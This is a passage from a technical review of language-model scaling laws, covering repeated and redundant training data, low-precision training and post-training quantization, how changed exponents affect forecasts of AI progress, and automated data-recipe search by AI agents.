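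However, the autoregressive baseline was probably too weak. Every model used a weight decay of 0.1, and Kim and colleagues found that the best values for a similar amount of text were 8 to 32 times higher. Some of diffusion's advantage may disappear against a well-regularised autoregressive model. The R\* of 31 is also twice Muennighoff and colleagues' original estimate, even though Prabhudesai and colleagues used the same corpus and training settings. This difference is a reason not to treat either number as a property of language models in general when forecasting.

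### Redundant text as hidden repetition

A model can see the same material many times in a single pass if the corpus contains many near-copies. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters for *Sub-Scaling Laws*, a version of the ACL paper by Chen and colleagues on data quality. On large datasets, the loss fell more slowly than fits to shorter runs had predicted. They attribute this to redundant data and to training on too many tokens for the size of the model.

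One study measured redundancy by grouping similar texts into clusters and calculating a density, which is higher when many texts lie close together. The Pile had a density of 0.64. Removing duplicates lowered it to 0.56, and selecting texts from sparser regions lowered it to 0.47. Performance improved more slowly with scale on the denser data. This comparison does not isolate redundancy, because selecting sparse text also changes the subjects and styles in the corpus.

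Their revised law multiplies the two coefficients in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula by factors that grow with model size and data. It reduced the average prediction error from 2.5% to 0.16% for runs of 500 billion tokens, but was slightly worse than the original law for runs of 5 billion. The factors follow logistic curves, so the loss curve is shallower while they rise and returns to the original exponent once they level off.

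The paper's theoretical argument implies a more lasting change. Chen and colleagues write the total information in n redundant samples as a falling power of n, which would mean that adding data removes information, but the argument works if the power describes the information in each new sample. If that information falls as n^(−c), with c below 1, the total grows as n^(1−c), and the scaling exponent with respect to raw data drops from β to β(1 − c).

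Fang and colleagues counted near-duplicates in Common Crawl and found that 20 times as much of it yielded only about five times as much unique text. If extra copies were worthless, this would make a β of 0.35 look like 0.19 when plotted against raw tokens. If every document had the same number of copies, about six in the larger dataset, the repetition formula implies that β would look like 0.34. Real duplicates are spread unevenly, which can do more damage. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier finding that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times significantly degrades a model, but they found no gain on benchmarks from deduplicating their own data.

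Chen and colleagues' evidence on tokens per parameter is harder to interpret. The slope of loss against compute became shallower as tokens per parameter rose to about 50, then stayed near 0.052 up to 1,700. They did not include a loss floor when fitting this slope, so it would become shallower as models approached the floor even if the true exponent were constant.

### When several passes improve the exponent

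Repeating data could make the loss curve steeper when loss is plotted against unique examples instead of total tokens. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) proves that this can happen in a simple model trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one example at a time. As in Zhang and Du's calculation, the k-th eigenvalue of the data is assumed to fall as k^(−b), and the loss from not having learned the k-th mode as k^(−a). (Lin and colleagues swap a and b.) Ignoring constants and logarithms, the model learns t^(1/b) modes in t updates, so one pass over D examples leaves a loss of D^(−(a−1)/b).

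With more passes over the data, the model learns more modes, but label noise adds an error of about 1/D for each mode learned. This error balances the error from the unlearned modes when the model has learned D^(1/a) modes. Reaching that point takes D^(b/a) updates and leaves a loss of D^(−(a−1)/a).

When b is larger than a, making many passes over the data instead of one therefore raises the exponent from (a−1)/b to (a−1)/a. The simulations used a = 1.5 and b = 2, for which the theory gives exponents of 0.25 for one pass and 0.33 for many. The fitted slopes were close to these values.

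Repetition improves the exponent only if the model is large enough for data to be the bottleneck and the number of passes grows with the dataset, as D^(b/a − 1). In the simulated case this is the cube root of D, so a thousand times more data requires ten times as many passes. When b is smaller than a, repetition does not improve the exponent further, because one pass with a well-chosen step size already reaches the better exponent.

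Repeating data can improve the data exponent without improving the compute exponent. Lin and colleagues show that as compute C (updates times parameters) increases, the best loss falls at the same rate with one pass or many. With many passes, the number of distinct examples needed grows only as C^(1/2) in the simulated case, instead of C^(2/3), which helps developers who are short of text but not those who are short of compute.

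Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea of a constant R\* in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*. They analyse linear regression and ask how much larger a dataset would have to be for a single pass to match several passes over the original. When every eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive value, this ratio levels off as the number of passes grows, at a value proportional to the logarithm of the dataset size. The scaling exponent is 1 with or without repetition. This logarithmic growth depends on the learning rate being constant, and with a suitably decaying rate the ratio stays below a fixed limit.

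In their second case, features become rarer and weaker down the ranking, and the labels have no noise. The limit on useful repetition then grows as a power of the dataset size. In the simulated example, the theoretical power was 2/7 (0.286) and the fitted power was 0.279. Because of this growth, unlimited repetition raises the scaling exponent in the example from 0.78 to 1.

To test the idea on language models, Yan and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model for 100 epochs on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. They measured how many epochs it took for repeated text to fall to 75% of the value of new text. This took longer for larger datasets, at about 0.80·log U + 5.21 epochs, where U is the dataset size in billions of tokens. If the logarithm is natural, that is about 3.9 epochs for the smallest dataset and 5.8 for the largest. With R\* = 15.4, the original formula gives about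 11 epochs for every dataset.

That growth is the best evidence that repetition could change the data exponent of a language model, but it comes from five datasets spanning a factor of ten. Over such a short range, logarithmic growth is hard to distinguish from a power law with a small exponent, and only a power law would change the data exponent. The multipliers that Kim and colleagues report are nearly constant and show no sign of power-law growth.

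A simpler explanation for the flattening against total tokens is that the one-pass law does not apply to repeated text. That law, unchanged, explained 14% of the variation in loss across the 182 runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. It explained 78% when effective data and effective parameters replaced the raw counts and the exponents stayed the same. The experiments on language models therefore support the view that repetition changes the effective quantity of data, and that an exponent fitted to total tokens mostly reflects how often the text was repeated.

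## Training and storing models at lower numerical precision

Storing a model's numbers less precisely seems to reduce its effective parameters, much as repeating text reduces the effective data. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained at low precision behaves like a smaller model with unchanged scaling exponents. They also found that when a developer reduces the precision after training, extra training data can make the final model worse, which a falling power law cannot describe.

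### Bits and rounding

A number stored in b bits can take 2^b values, which is 65,536 at 16 bits, 256 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. Quantization rounds a model's numbers to such a limited set. Integer formats space the allowed values evenly. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, a 4-bit integer format can use steps of 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. With 8 bits the steps are about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes 0.342. Floating-point formats use some bits for a number's rough size and the rest for its digits, so the steps are finer for small numbers. The usual format for training has been BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format.

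A developer can train at 16 bits and round the weights once at the end, which is called post-training quantization. The finished model then takes less memory and often runs faster. Alternatively, the developer can use rounded numbers throughout training and keep a more precise copy of the weights to accumulate small updates, so that the weights can adapt to the rounding. Rounding only the weights does not reduce training compute, because the hardware still multiplies at high precision. To reduce it, the developer also has to round the activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers.

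### Effective parameters

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They varied the precision of the weights, the activations and the attention cache (intermediate results that the model reuses for later tokens), mostly between 3 and 12 bits. They kept Hoffmann and colleagues' formula but replaced N with an effective parameter count:

N_eff = N·(1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w))·(1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a))·(1 − e^(−P_c/γ_c))

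P_w, P_a and P_c are the numbers of bits for the weights, activations and cache, and each γ measures how sensitive that part is to rounding. Each bracket is close to 1 at 16 bits and shrinks with fewer bits. The fits also include a constant offset n in each exponential, e^(n − P/γ), which the main formula omits for readability.

With the fitted constants and offsets, the effective parameter count, N_eff, is 83% of the nominal count for a model that uses 8 bits throughout and 19% for one that uses 4 bits. The table shows the resulting model-size term, A·N_eff^(−α), in nats.

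| Parameters | 8 bits | 4 bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.504 | 1.043 | 2.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.161 | 0.333 | 2.07 |
| 10 billion | 0.051 | 0.106 | 2.07 |

The ratio is the same in every row because α is 0.4965 at both precisions. A 4-bit model needs 4.3 times as many parameters to match an 8-bit model of any size. When only the weights are rounded, it needs 1.3 times as many.

If training compute is proportional to N, D and the number of bits, the best precision is the one that gives the most effective parameters per bit, and it does not depend on the budget. Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8 bits. Compared with a 16-bit model, an 8-bit model needs 1.2 times the parameters at half the compute per parameter, so the compute multiplier is about 1.7 at every scale. On real hardware the saving is usually smaller. Without the offsets, the simplified formula with the same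 constants would put the optimum below 4 bits.

The researchers checked their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters trained in floating-point formats, and the best precision was again close to 7 or 8 bits. They also compared other formulas on held-out runs, where one using effective parameters explained 82% of the variation in loss, one using effective data explained 74%, and one using both explained 84%. None of these formulas lets α or β depend on the number of bits, and the researchers set α equal to β for convenience. The runs show that fixed exponents describe low-precision training reasonably well, but nobody fitted separate exponents at each precision to see whether they changed.

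### When more data makes the stored model worse

For models trained at 16 bits and rounded afterwards, Kumar and colleagues added another term to the loss. With their constants it is

added loss = 0.185·D^0.507·N^(−0.344)·e^(−P/0.591)

where P is the number of bits per weight after rounding. The damage grows with the amount of training data, shrinks with model size and becomes 5.4 times larger for each bit removed. The table applies the formula to a model with 30 million parameters, the smallest they trained, over the range of data they used.

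| Training tokens (billions) | Data term | Loss at 16 bits | Added at 3 bits | Loss at 3 bits | Loss at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 0.14 | 4.24 | 4.13 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 3.95 | 0.20 | 4.15 | 3.99 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 3.85 | 0.28 | 4.13 | 3.90 |
| 13 | 0.17 | 3.77 | 0.41 | 4.18 | 3.85 |
| 26 | 0.12 | 3.72 | 0.59 | 4.31 | 3.83 |

The data term falls as D^(−0.50) throughout the table, but the 3-bit loss starts to rise after about 5 billion tokens, when another token increases the loss from rounding by as much as it reduces the data term. The formula puts this turning point at about 29 billion tokens for 4 bits. For 8 bits it is about 25 trillion, far more text than it would make sense to use for so small a model.

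Kumar and colleagues observed the rise directly in their smallest models, and the damage also grew with data under two other rounding methods. They suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same rounding error destroys more, although they call their theoretical explanations speculative. They describe the damage as roughly a function of tokens per parameter, but their fitted exponents, taken literally, imply that it still grows slowly, as N^0.16, when data and parameters are scaled together.

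Low-precision training largely avoids the problem. In the combined law, later rounding degrades models less if they were trained at lower precision, and there is no degradation from rounding if a model is stored at its training precision.

Studies disagree about how much of the growth comes from the data. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) attributes most of it to the learning-rate schedule. Kumar and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate throughout the run. When the later study repeated the comparison with a schedule that keeps the rate constant and lowers it only at the end, the damage grew more slowly for a model with 70 million parameters and stayed stable for one with 160 million. Kumar and colleagues still saw the damage grow when they tried a different schedule on their smallest model, but that schedule also lowered the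 rate steadily. The power of D in the added term may therefore be specific to one training recipe rather than apply to quantization in general.

### Better methods keep more of the parameters

Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *QuEST* how much the effective-parameter factor depends on the quantization method. Before rounding, their method applies a Hadamard transform, a fixed rotation that spreads out unusually large values. It then chooses the spacing between rounding levels that minimises the rounding error for a bell-shaped distribution. During training, it ignores the update signal for values that rounding has moved too far.

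They trained models with 30 to 800 million parameters on C4, mostly with 100 tokens per parameter, and used a separate multiplier on N for each precision. The table compares these multipliers with those implied by Kumar and colleagues' constants when only weights and activations are rounded.

| Bits | Kumar and colleagues | QuEST | QuEST, per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | | 0.16 | 0.08 |
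| 3 | | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Kumar and colleagues' runs often diverged with activations at 3 bits, whereas QuEST trained stably down to 1 bit. A 1-bit model is still inefficient, since a multiplier of 0.02 means it needs 50 times as many parameters. The most efficient precision fell from 7 or 8 bits to 4, at least for the compute needed to run the model. QuEST still uses 16 bits for the backward pass, which calculates the updates and takes about two-thirds of the training compute.

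The two columns come from different datasets, and Kumar and colleagues rounded activations more coarsely, with one scale for a whole block of values. Still, a threefold difference at 4 bits is too large to treat the factor as a fixed property of 4-bit numbers. Panferov and colleagues write that the Hadamard step improves the coefficients without altering the scaling laws. They base this on 4 bits remaining the best choice when they removed the step, but they did not report separate exponents with and without it.

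In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) fit separate exponents for two ways of rounding weights. One used evenly spaced values, and the other used k-means clustering to place the allowed values where the weights are concentrated. Their models had 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters and trained on 8 to 50 billion tokens. They obtained α = 0.63 and β = 0.40 for k-means, and α = 0.55 and β = 0.46 for even spacing.

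Under the formula, the choice of format cannot change either exponent, even though the fitted values differ. As the number of bits grows, both formats approach the same unquantized model, which can have only one α and one β. The two parameter exponents must therefore differ because of fitting error or because the formula is slightly wrong, and neither would be surprising when model sizes span only a factor of five. The differences also nearly cancel in the compute exponents, which are 0.245 and 0.250.

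Maskey and colleagues conclude from their fits that the lowest stable precision is best for a given amount of memory. Their formula guarantees this result whatever the value of γ, because it has a single bracket, 1 − e^(−P/γ), without an offset, and that bracket divided by P always falls as P rises. In a more informative direct test, they trained three models whose weights take up about the same memory, using k-means for the smaller formats.

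| Model | Effective parameters, from the fit (billions) | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 4.0 | 33.2 | 27.9 | 12.8 |
| 12 billion, 4 bits | 8.7 | 50.9 | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| 31 billion, 1 bit | 9.7 | 51.6 | 45.3 | 18.3 |

GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and HumanEval of programming tasks. The 4-bit model did far better than the 16-bit one, and the 1-bit model did about as well as the 4-bit one, much as one would expect from their effective parameter counts. The comparison holds memory constant but not training compute, since the largest model takes nearly eight times as much compute as the smallest to train on the same number of tokens.

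### Floating-point training

Kumar and colleagues fitted their main law to integer formats. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*, found that it predicted the loss poorly for floating-point formats with very few bits. From 366 runs, with 41 to 679 million parameters in the main experiments and 10 to 100 billion tokens, they derived a different law:

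L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + q·D^β/N^α

Here q depends on the number format and on how many values share a scale factor. The penalty resembles the one for rounding after training, but it applies to models trained at low precision from the start. A fit that let the penalty's powers of D and N vary gave values close to β and α, and a multiplier on the ordinary loss close to 1. This is modest evidence that the original law still holds apart from the penalty.

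The loss reaches its minimum where the penalty equals the data term, at

D = (B·N^α/q)^(1/(2β))

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the researchers estimate this critical data size at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in an 8-bit format and 0.4 trillion in a 4-bit format. All three are well above the 100 billion tokens used in the main experiments. The law predicted the losses of models with 1.2, 7 and 70 billion parameters, which the researchers had left out of the fit.

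If α is less than twice β, the critical data size grows more slowly than the model, so a developer who kept tokens per parameter constant would eventually exceed it. Kumar and colleagues' law for low-precision training has no such limit, because having fewer effective parameters raises the loss by the same amount however long training lasts. The QuEST runs can't settle the disagreement because they used about 100 tokens per parameter, and a 4-bit model with 1 billion parameters would reach the limit at 400.

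The laws also differ on the best precision. In Sun and colleagues' law, the best precision rises slowly with the compute budget, staying between 4 and 8 bits from 10^21 to 10^31 operations.

### Rounding error in linear regression

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, looked for a theoretical reason why some experiments suggest a smaller effective model and others an added penalty. They analysed a linear model trained in one pass over the data, with eigenvalues that fall as k^(−b). Ignoring constants, their upper bound on the error is

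floor + N_eff^(−(b−1)) + D_eff^(−(b−1)/b) + rounding floor

The scaling exponents are the same as in full-precision training. Rounding always reduces the effective amount of data and adds an error floor. Its effect on the effective number of parameters (N_eff) depends on how the rounding error varies with the size of the number being rounded. In floating-point formats, the error is roughly proportional to that size, so weak modes get small errors and the model keeps all its parameters (N_eff = N). In integer formats, the error is about the same for every number, so it overwhelms the weakest modes and makes the parameters devoted to them useless.

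In the integer case, the bound keeps its form only if N_eff replaces N, and the ratio between them changes with model size. A larger model reaches weaker modes, so a fixed rounding error does more damage to it. According to the formula for N_eff, rounding barely changes the effective size while the weakest mode is much stronger than the rounding error. Beyond that point, the effective size falls as the model grows. The bound therefore flattens and then rises when plotted against the actual number of parameters, even though the exponent on N_eff stays the same. A developer would have to add bits as the model grew to stay on the original power law.

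The evidence that integer rounding shrinks the effective model size is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues could not show the shrinkage in their lower bound, which leaves open whether it is unavoidable. Their simulations matched the predicted exponents closely, but the integer rounding error was so small (10^(−8)) that, by their formula, the effective size differed from the real one by at most about 1%. The theory also explains only part of the experimental results. Its rounding floor for floating-point numbers does not grow with the data, so it does not produce Sun and colleagues' critical data size. Kumar and colleagues fitted floating-point runs with an effective parameter count, as did Panferov and colleagues, so the number format alone does not determine which law fits.

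### Extrapolating without the precision term

A forecast based on the original law's exponents can fail even when those exponents stay fixed. Suppose a researcher measures the 30-million-parameter model only after it has been trained and rounded to 4 bits, then subtracts the loss that unlimited data would leave at 16 bits. By Kumar and colleagues' formula, the remaining loss falls from 0.53 nats at 1.5 billion tokens to 0.25 at 13 billion, which looks like an exponent of 0.35. Extrapolating to 130 billion tokens with that exponent gives 0.11 nats, but the formula gives 0.30 because the loss added by rounding now exceeds the shrinking data term.

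β stays at 0.50 throughout. The apparent exponent is lower because the loss is the sum of a falling term and a rising one, which no single exponent describes. Fitting the 16-bit losses instead would recover β but predict only 0.05 nats at 130 billion tokens, which is even further from the loss of the 4-bit model that people would use. Under these laws, forecasting a quantized model's loss requires the precision and rounding method as well as the number of parameters and tokens.

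## What a changed exponent does to a forecast, and what automated search adds

If a new recipe raises the compute exponent, its benefit depends on how far a forecast reaches beyond the measured runs. Suppose the old recipe has a compute exponent of γ and the new one γ′, both have the same loss floor, and they reach the same loss at a compute budget C₀. When compute grows from C₀ to C, their reducible losses shrink by factors of (C/C₀)^γ and (C/C₀)^γ′. If m is the compute multiplier, then

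(m·C/C₀)^γ = (C/C₀)^γ′

and therefore

m = (C/C₀)^(γ′/γ − 1)

Only the ratio of the two exponents matters. The table applies the formula to exponents from the range that Ardalani and colleagues fitted to filtered web text. For comparison, the last column shows a recipe that only shifts the curve and saves a constant factor of three.

| Compute relative to C₀ | Exponent raised from 0.12 to 0.13 | Exponent raised from 0.10 to 0.13 | Shifted curve |
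|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 1.8 | 7.9 | 3 |
| 1 million times | 3.2 | 63 | 3 |

Raising the exponent from 0.12 to 0.13 still helps less than the constant gain after a thousandfold increase in compute, and overtakes it at about 530,000 times C₀. Raising the exponent from 0.10 to 0.13 overtakes the constant gain after a 39-fold increase in compute.

The errors in fitted exponents are as large as these changes, since Ardalani and colleagues' two sets of fits differ by up to 0.03. If the old exponent is 0.12 and the new one is between 0.11 and 0.15, the multiplier after a thousandfold increase is between 0.6 and 5.6. The new recipe could therefore be worse than the old one or better than the constant gain. If the old exponent is 0.10, the same range gives multipliers from 2 to 32.

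Exponents differ even more between research groups. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a compute exponent of 0.093 for the transformer, close to Porian and colleagues' values, and compares it with 0.154 for Hoffmann and colleagues, who used a different tokenizer and different data. A forecaster who mistook this gap for the effect of a better recipe would predict a 93-fold multiplier after a thousandfold increase in compute.

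### Forecasts for a fixed recipe and forecasts by date

A developer predicts the loss of a large training run by fitting a scaling law to small runs that use the same recipe. If the developer then switches to a recipe with a different exponent, the forecast no longer applies, and the developer has to train new small runs and fit again.

A forecast of AI capability at a given date extends the past rate of progress, which already includes the effects of growing compute budgets and steadily improving recipes. Forecasters often combine the two into effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, which evaluates AI models, defines the progress between two models as the increase in compute the weaker one would have needed to match the stronger one without new algorithms. METR asked forecasters how likely effective compute was to grow as much in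 some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

A recipe with a larger exponent changes a forecast by date only if it speeds up algorithmic progress overall. Suppose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and better algorithms add 2.83-fold, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates. Effective compute then grows 11.6-fold a year. Permanently raising the exponent from 0.12 to 0.13 would multiply that annual growth by a further 1.12, and raising it from 0.10 to 0.13 would multiply it by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute would grow about 5% faster with the smaller change and 17% faster with the larger one. If the larger exponent replaced one of the usual improvements instead of adding to them, the trend might not change.

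### Gains that grow with compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues based the 2.83-fold rate on hundreds of published language models from 2012 to 2023. Over the whole period, it amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Their main model keeps the exponents fixed. In an appendix, they let the exponents change over time, but the fitted rates of change were tiny. One version with changing exponents predicted held-out results about as well as models that assumed no algorithmic progress, and Ho and colleagues judged the effect negligible.

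Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained their own models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and came to a different conclusion. They first removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time, including its optimizer, normalization and position encoding. Most of these components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They then trained three families of models at several sizes: modern transformers, transformers without most of the improvements made since 2017, and LSTMs. The two kinds of transformer had nearly identical exponents, but the LSTMs had a smaller one. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss.

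When extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a gain of 352-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues' balance between model size and data multiplies that by 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. This is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year instead of 2.83-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the first two changes, whose value grows with compute.

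The 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the scale of the experiments. The largest transformers had 29 million parameters, and training one on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^17 FLOPs. The 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But researchers have put far more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

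The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ho and colleagues looked for exponents that change gradually over the years, whereas the switch to transformers was a one-time change. Compute budgets also grew steadily over the same period, so a gain that depends on compute is hard to distinguish from one that depends on the date.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, an estimate of constant yearly progress overstates the gains for developers with small budgets. It also becomes unreliable if compute stops growing, because much of the yearly gain would stop too. The rate also depends on the model used as the baseline. They imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all using one further improvement worth a factor of two at every scale. The efficiency of this series grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers.

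By the multiplier formula, a multiplier that grows 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold corresponds to an exponent ratio of about 1.35. Raising an exponent from 0.10 to 0.13 is a ratio of 1.3, so a data recipe that did this would matter almost as much as the switch to transformers. A few unstable fits are weak evidence for such a large effect.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the consequences with an extreme model:

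capability = min(A, T)·T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute increases, so even a sudden leap in automated research would have no effect without more hardware. The paper also gives a less restrictive explanation of the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have found other improvements.

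Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets. Patel and Han (2026) did, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models on combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOPs. At that budget, judged by ten benchmarks, the newest data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 and the newest model recipe gave 3.7. Changing both gave a multiplier of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44, so anyone who combines published improvements this way will overestimate progress.

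Patel and Han do not fit an exponent for each dataset. They suspect that better data matters less for larger models, which Mohri and colleagues found can absorb poor text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that most software progress might come from data quality, but that changing some standard assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly an order of magnitude.

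### How well small runs choose data for large ones

Much of the automated search for data recipes concerns mixtures, meaning the shares of a training set that come from sources such as web pages, code and books. Training a full-sized model on every candidate mixture would take too much compute, so developers search with small proxy models, as *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains. One method, DoReMi, trains a single proxy, adjusts each source's share according to the proxy's losses, and reuses the resulting shares for the large model. Another, RegMix, trains many proxies on random mixtures, fits a regression that predicts performance from the shares, and chooses the mixture with the best predicted performance. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that RegMix relies on mixtures keeping roughly the same ranking as models grow.

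Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how well rankings of whole datasets at small scale predict their rankings at larger scale. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, with 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether results from small models predicted which dataset would give the better average on ten benchmarks at 1 billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset for about 80% of the 300 pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

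The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes, and none led to better choices than ranking at a single size with the same compute. Such fits could in principle detect a steeper slope, which a single-size ranking cannot. Either the slopes were too similar to matter over this range or the fits were too noisy to reveal the difference. The 1-billion-parameter models took only about 44 times as much compute as those with 150 million. Over that range, raising an exponent from 0.12 to 0.13 gives a multiplier of 1.4, which could reverse a ranking only between recipes that were already close. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.13 gives 3.1.

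Data mixtures found by automated search have transferred well across small increases in model size. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture for a later stage of training, found with an 8-billion-parameter model, still beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion. *FastMix* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that mixtures found with small models generalise to larger ones. But *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that the best mixture changes with model size, with larger models doing better when trained on more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), very small proxy models also tend to be inaccurate for mathematics and code because they train too little to learn them.

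Some developers respond by using larger proxies. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a search with about 60 models, each with about 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 60 billion tokens. That is about 3.6 trillion training tokens in total, nearly as many as DCLM-Baseline contains.

### What AI agents have found

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out the search by writing and revising selection programs. The agents chose about 2.6% of the documents in ClimbMix, a curated 400-billion-token dataset, using features such as length, repetition, topic and perplexity. After each attempt, they received results from 125-million-parameter models trained on part of the selection. One search was for low loss on held-out ClimbMix text, and another was for a high average score on 22 benchmark tasks. The researchers then tested the best recipe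 from each search at five sizes. The table shows the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Parameters | Random selection | Recipe chosen for loss | Recipe chosen for benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

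At 125 million parameters, the recipe chosen for loss saved about 2% of the compute, estimated from how much the loss falls at the next model size. The advantage shrank and then disappeared at larger sizes. Meng and colleagues report significantly lower loss than every baseline at all four sizes up to 897 million parameters, but this holds only if one takes the better of the two recipes at each size. At 1.3 billion, with roughly 200 times the compute of the search models, neither recipe beat random selection. The recipe chosen for benchmarks scored higher than random selection at four of the five sizes, but the gains were not statistically significant.

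ClimbMix is a hard test because earlier curation had already removed much of its bad text. A filter based on DCLM-Baseline's classifier made the loss clearly worse. The dataset came partly from an automated mixture search, and switching to it from FineWeb-Edu had cut the time needed to train a GPT-2-level model by 27%, a multiplier of about 1.4. Searching an uncurated pool might bring larger gains.

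Agents have also improved whole training recipes. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that agents improved three public recipes without humans choosing the experiments, although the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the transformer. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents had 50 experiments to improve a small pretraining run. Their best loss was 12.5% worse when they did not first read earlier research and examine the dataset. Published human research seems to have supplied much of what made these searches work. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trains agents to apply lessons from small experiments to large ones, with data mixtures among the tasks.

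### Whether search makes forecasts less reliable

A large search can mislead a forecaster because it picks the best of many noisy scores. If 200 recipes were equally good, the best would still score about 2.7 standard deviations better than average by luck. Meng and colleagues checked their chosen recipes with three further runs, and the small gain at 125 million parameters remained. In a separate comparison of document features, the best recipes beat random selection by only 1.7 to 2.1 standard deviations, which might be luck if those searches tried about as many recipes.

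Searching at small scale is also biased against recipes with larger exponents, because they have higher loss below the crossover. If the exponents are 0.12 and 0.13 and the proxy runs use a hundredth of the crossover compute, the recipe with the smaller exponent needs about two thirds as much compute as the other to reach the same loss. If the smaller exponent is 0.10, it needs a quarter as much. In AutoData, the recipe chosen for benchmarks had the lowest loss at 537 and 897 million parameters but a higher loss than random selection at 125 million, so a search guided only by the small models' loss would have rejected it.

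Automated search is arguably nothing new, because researchers already used small runs to choose recipes, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb. Any past trend therefore includes the effects of their successes and mistakes. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past dataset improvements look like the kind automated researchers could find by running experiments. On this view, automation would continue the same process faster.

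With a fixed-recipe forecast, the developer has to refit the curve whenever the recipe changes, so it makes little difference whether a person or an agent changed it. Agents may make refitting necessary more often. With a forecast by date, it is reasonable to expect the trend to continue as long as the pace of improvement stays the same. Small and fading gains like AutoData's give no reason to expect a break in the trend, but they come from models far smaller than frontier models.

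### The aggregate record in late 2026

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an earlier 90% acceleration, in April 2024, that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

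A steady trend is evidence against a large net acceleration among the models it covers, but the exponent could still have changed. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, raising the exponent from 0.10 to 0.13 would increase the pace from 14 points a year to about 16.4, and raising it from 0.12 to 0.13 would increase the pace to 14.7. Epoch's 90% intervals for single models are often around 5 points wide, so either change would be hard to see within a year. A larger change could also go unnoticed if other improvements slowed at the same time. Patel and Han add that much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which makes the index a poor guide to pretraining.

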